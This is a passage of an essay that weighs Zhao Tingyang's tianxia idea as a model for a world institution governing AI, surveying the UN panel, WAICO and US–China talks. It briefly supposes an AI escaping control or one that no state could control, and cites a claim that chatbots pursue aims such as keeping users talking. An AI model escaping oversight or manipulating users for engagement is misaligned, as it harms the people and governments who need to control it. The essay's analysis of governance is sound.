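Zhao's theory of how China grew suggests a third possible route. He compares early China to a whirlpool that drew in neighbouring peoples through its writing, classic texts and political ideas. In an exchange recorded by Zhao and colleagues, Roger Ames asked him in Berlin whether Europe could form its own tianxia in this way. Zhao answered that Europe had missed two chances. The first was under Napoleon, when France could have organized something like the European Union instead of making war on its neighbours. The second was before the First World War, when a powerful Germany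 could have adopted democratic reforms.

A world institution for AI could draw in countries like a whirlpool if membership were valuable enough. A few states might start it and offer advanced chips, AI models and new medicines to any country that accepted inspections. The Montreal Protocol attracted members in a similar way, by restricting trade with countries that hadn't joined.

Laos or Ethiopia could gain a lot from access to advanced AI through the institution, but the United States and China, whose membership would matter most, already have it. They would join only if they wanted protection from each other's mistakes or from an AI that neither could control.

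#### A shared danger

Zhao also hopes that danger will lead the world to unite. In the 2024 interview, he says that global challenges may force humanity to rethink how it organizes itself. He also says that politics has grown in scale throughout history, from tribes to states to the international system, and concludes that it will necessarily expand to the whole world.

That history is weak support for his conclusion. Many states grew by conquering their neighbours, and he rejects conquest as a way to create tianxia. The need for an institution also doesn't guarantee that an effective one will emerge. After 1918, Europe needed a way to prevent another world war, and the League of Nations failed to do so. The United Nations was built by survivors of a catastrophe, but a species-level disaster might leave nobody to build an institution. A smaller AI disaster could have a similar effect to the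 Second World War, but we can't count on one that is serious enough to prompt action and still leaves people able to act.

Dong (2025), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that even the threat of extinction hasn't united governments because they compete over how to define the danger. American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models makes American companies essential partners in controlling it. European talk of trustworthy AI favours Europe's experience as a regulator, and China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. Dong may be too cynical about the scientists who warn about AI, but the argument explains why governments can all agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about what an institution should control.

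### Has tianxia ever existed?

Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan University, told Zhao in Berlin that nobody had ever achieved tianxia, even in antiquity. Clear historical records begin only when the Zhou were in decline and their lords were fighting many wars. The earlier Western Zhou period might qualify, but it lasted just 275 years and too little evidence survives to reconstruct it. The Roman Empire lasted longer and, in Sun's view, governed more effectively. Later Chinese dynasties spoke of tianxia while ruling despotically.

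Sun also explained the failure more generally, arguing that each Zhou domain was a separate unit that naturally tended to go its own way, much like the individuals in modern political theory. If tianxia couldn't hold such units together in a relatively closed ancient world, it would be harder to achieve among nearly 200 modern states.

Zhao replied that his theory doesn't depend on what happened under the Zhou. He sees the philosopher's job as passing on and developing great ideas, and leaves the facts to historians. He readily accepted that the Zhou never achieved their ideal, since they ruled an area smaller than modern China. He cared more about the principles, aims and structure of their idea than about how well they had carried it out.

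He disputed one part of the history, arguing that the political model lasted about 800 years, although effective Zhou rule lasted only 275. The strong lords of the later period, he said, wanted to become the new masters of tianxia and never tried to replace it with another system.

The reply is enough to defend tianxia as an ideal. No one had abolished slavery worldwide before the nineteenth century, and that was no argument against trying. But Sun also questions whether tianxia can work, and to answer that Zhao needs evidence. The Zhou system is his only example of a tianxia system that held together, and if he relies on it, he has to explain why it broke down.

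Zhao's own account of how the tianxia system ended is discouraging. He told Sun that the first emperor of Qin meant to restore it until his minister Li Si changed his mind. Li Si argued that a centralized state would be smaller than a world without an outside, but its ruler would have more real power and wouldn't have to fear wars among his lords. A modern president deciding whether to share control of AI would face much the same choice, and Zhao doesn't offer a better answer to Li Si's argument than the emperor had.

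### What exists in late 2026

#### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve as individual experts rather than representatives of their governments. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses the capabilities, benefits and risks of non-military AI, but it can't tell anyone what to do about them.

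The UN's AI panel looks a little like the scientific committee in Zhao's smart democracy, but has no veto. It faces a similar problem in choosing and protecting its experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that governments want scientific advice that takes account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to give credible advice. Giving the panel a veto now would put it under far more political pressure.

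The same UN resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) reports that governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups planned to attend its two-day first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. By November new co-chairs were preparing the second meeting, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggested that they use the panel's findings to organize it. The dialogue lets countries without large AI companies raise their concerns, but it can't make rules.

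#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further by founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. The United States is not a member.

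The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the organization will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. It mentions no power to inspect companies, license AI systems or punish violators. The treaty binds the states that join it, but it seems to commit them only to cooperate, not to limit the AI they build.

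WAICO's name and its promise to benefit all humanity resemble Zhao's language, but its membership is far from "no outside", and it focuses more on sharing AI than on restricting it. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping presents it as an answer to the call of the Global South. At the same conference, he promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. This could attract members in the way Zhao's whirlpool did, but the Shanghai headquarters won't reassure people who already suspect tianxia of putting China at the centre.

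#### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most, have made some limited commitments to each other. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the talks aren't necessarily limited to machines smarter than people.

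Bessent wants the U.S. and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. A government would need to know both if it learned that an AI system had escaped.

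Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". This extends a 2024 understanding between President Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new commitment will work. For example, a missile defence system may have to fire within seconds, and it isn't clear whether that would count as a major action.

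The commitments, together with the UN bodies and WAICO, compare as follows:

| Body or understanding | Who belongs | What it may decide | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 individual experts | The content of its own assessments | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and others taking part | What to discuss | Nobody |
| WAICO | 29 founding states, including China and Russia | Its own cooperation programmes | Its members, but with no known limits on AI projects |
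| US–China talks and incident channel | Two governments | What to discuss and when to send a warning | No published rules |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Two governments | Nothing further | Both, politically, but without inspection |

None of these is a world institution in Zhao's sense. A company could train a self-improving AI without permission from any of them.

### China's official position

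China's government officially emphasizes state sovereignty rather than an authority above the states, which critics who treat tianxia as a plan for Chinese power might expect it to support. The WAICO agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter, which is based on the sovereign equality of all UN members. Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for respect for national sovereignty and supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework. His broader 2025 Global Governance Initiative has sovereign equality as its first principle.

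Zhao objects that the UN has no power above its members, but China's government has good reason to like this arrangement. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it can veto any binding decision there. Under Zhao's world constitution, it would presumably lose that protection, and voters or experts from other countries could stop a Chinese AI project.

Xi shares some of Zhao's aims. In Shenzhen he asked the United States to coordinate with China to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Both governments would also remain sovereign, so either could stop coordinating.

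The American position is further from Zhao's. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. The two leaders disagree about how much states should cooperate, but neither has proposed an authority above states.

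### Which steps would lead towards Zhao's design?

A step moves towards world sovereignty if it gives a common body some final authority. The body might be able to bind a state that voted against a rule, give orders directly to companies, or prevent a member from leaving when the rules become inconvenient. Other steps can make the world safer while leaving all final decisions with the states:

| Step | What it would change | Direction |
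|---|---|---|
| Agreed thresholds for AI incident warnings | Governments would hear about accidents sooner | Cooperation among states |
| A US–China limit on AI training, which each side checks | Neither would have to race the other | Cooperation among states |
| Permanent international inspectors with a right of entry | A common body could look for violations without asking each time | Partly towards Zhao |
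| Majority votes that tighten the limits for everyone | A state that lost a vote would still have to comply | Towards Zhao |
| World licences for the most dangerous AI projects | Companies would need permission from outside their own country | Towards Zhao |
| A court whose jurisdiction members can't refuse | No state could declare its own project a domestic matter | Towards Zhao |

The first two steps are the most urgent, because they need only two governments and could reduce the danger within a few years. They wouldn't necessarily lead to the others. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and more than 60 years later it still connects only those two governments.

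Dong would be content with this kind of cooperation. He thinks a unified framework for AI risk is "neither achievable nor necessary", and that countries should run "competitive governance laboratories" and learn from each other's results. This is sensible for problems such as biased hiring software, where a bad policy does limited harm and others can avoid repeating it, but it is a poor way to handle a technology that could kill everyone, because one failed experiment might do so before other countries could learn from it.

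In *A Grand Global Collaboration*, the Tsinghua economists David Daokui Li and Shuyu Wu propose something closer to Zhao's design, a "Grand AI Constitution" that would set binding minimum safety standards and ban the most dangerous kinds of AI. They want it to be enforced, and they don't require states to settle their other disagreements first. But they don't specify who would enforce it, and they would have scientists and companies write the text, which would let companies help choose their own limits.

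Their proposal also includes regular conventions at which humans would negotiate with AI as an equal. They believe AI is already conscious, since chatbots pursue aims such as keeping users talking. This is weak evidence, because a thermostat also pursues an aim. Zhao would probably see such a convention as a sign that the prohibition had come too late. Governments could adopt the proposed constitution without the conventions.

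The best precedent for a first step towards Zhao's design is the European Coal and Steel Community. In 1951, six years after the Second World War, France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries, which were essential for making weapons, under a common High Authority. The Authority could tax and fine companies directly, while the member states kept control of almost everything else. The Community began work within about two years of the French proposal, without a common currency or language.

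Governments could give a similar body authority over only the largest AI training projects. This would be harder than it was for the Europeans, who were neighbours and had American support. West Germany, having been defeated, was also eager to regain its standing. The United States and China are rivals, and each hopes to win. Washington would have to drop its opposition to global regulation, and Beijing would have to accept decisions it couldn't veto.
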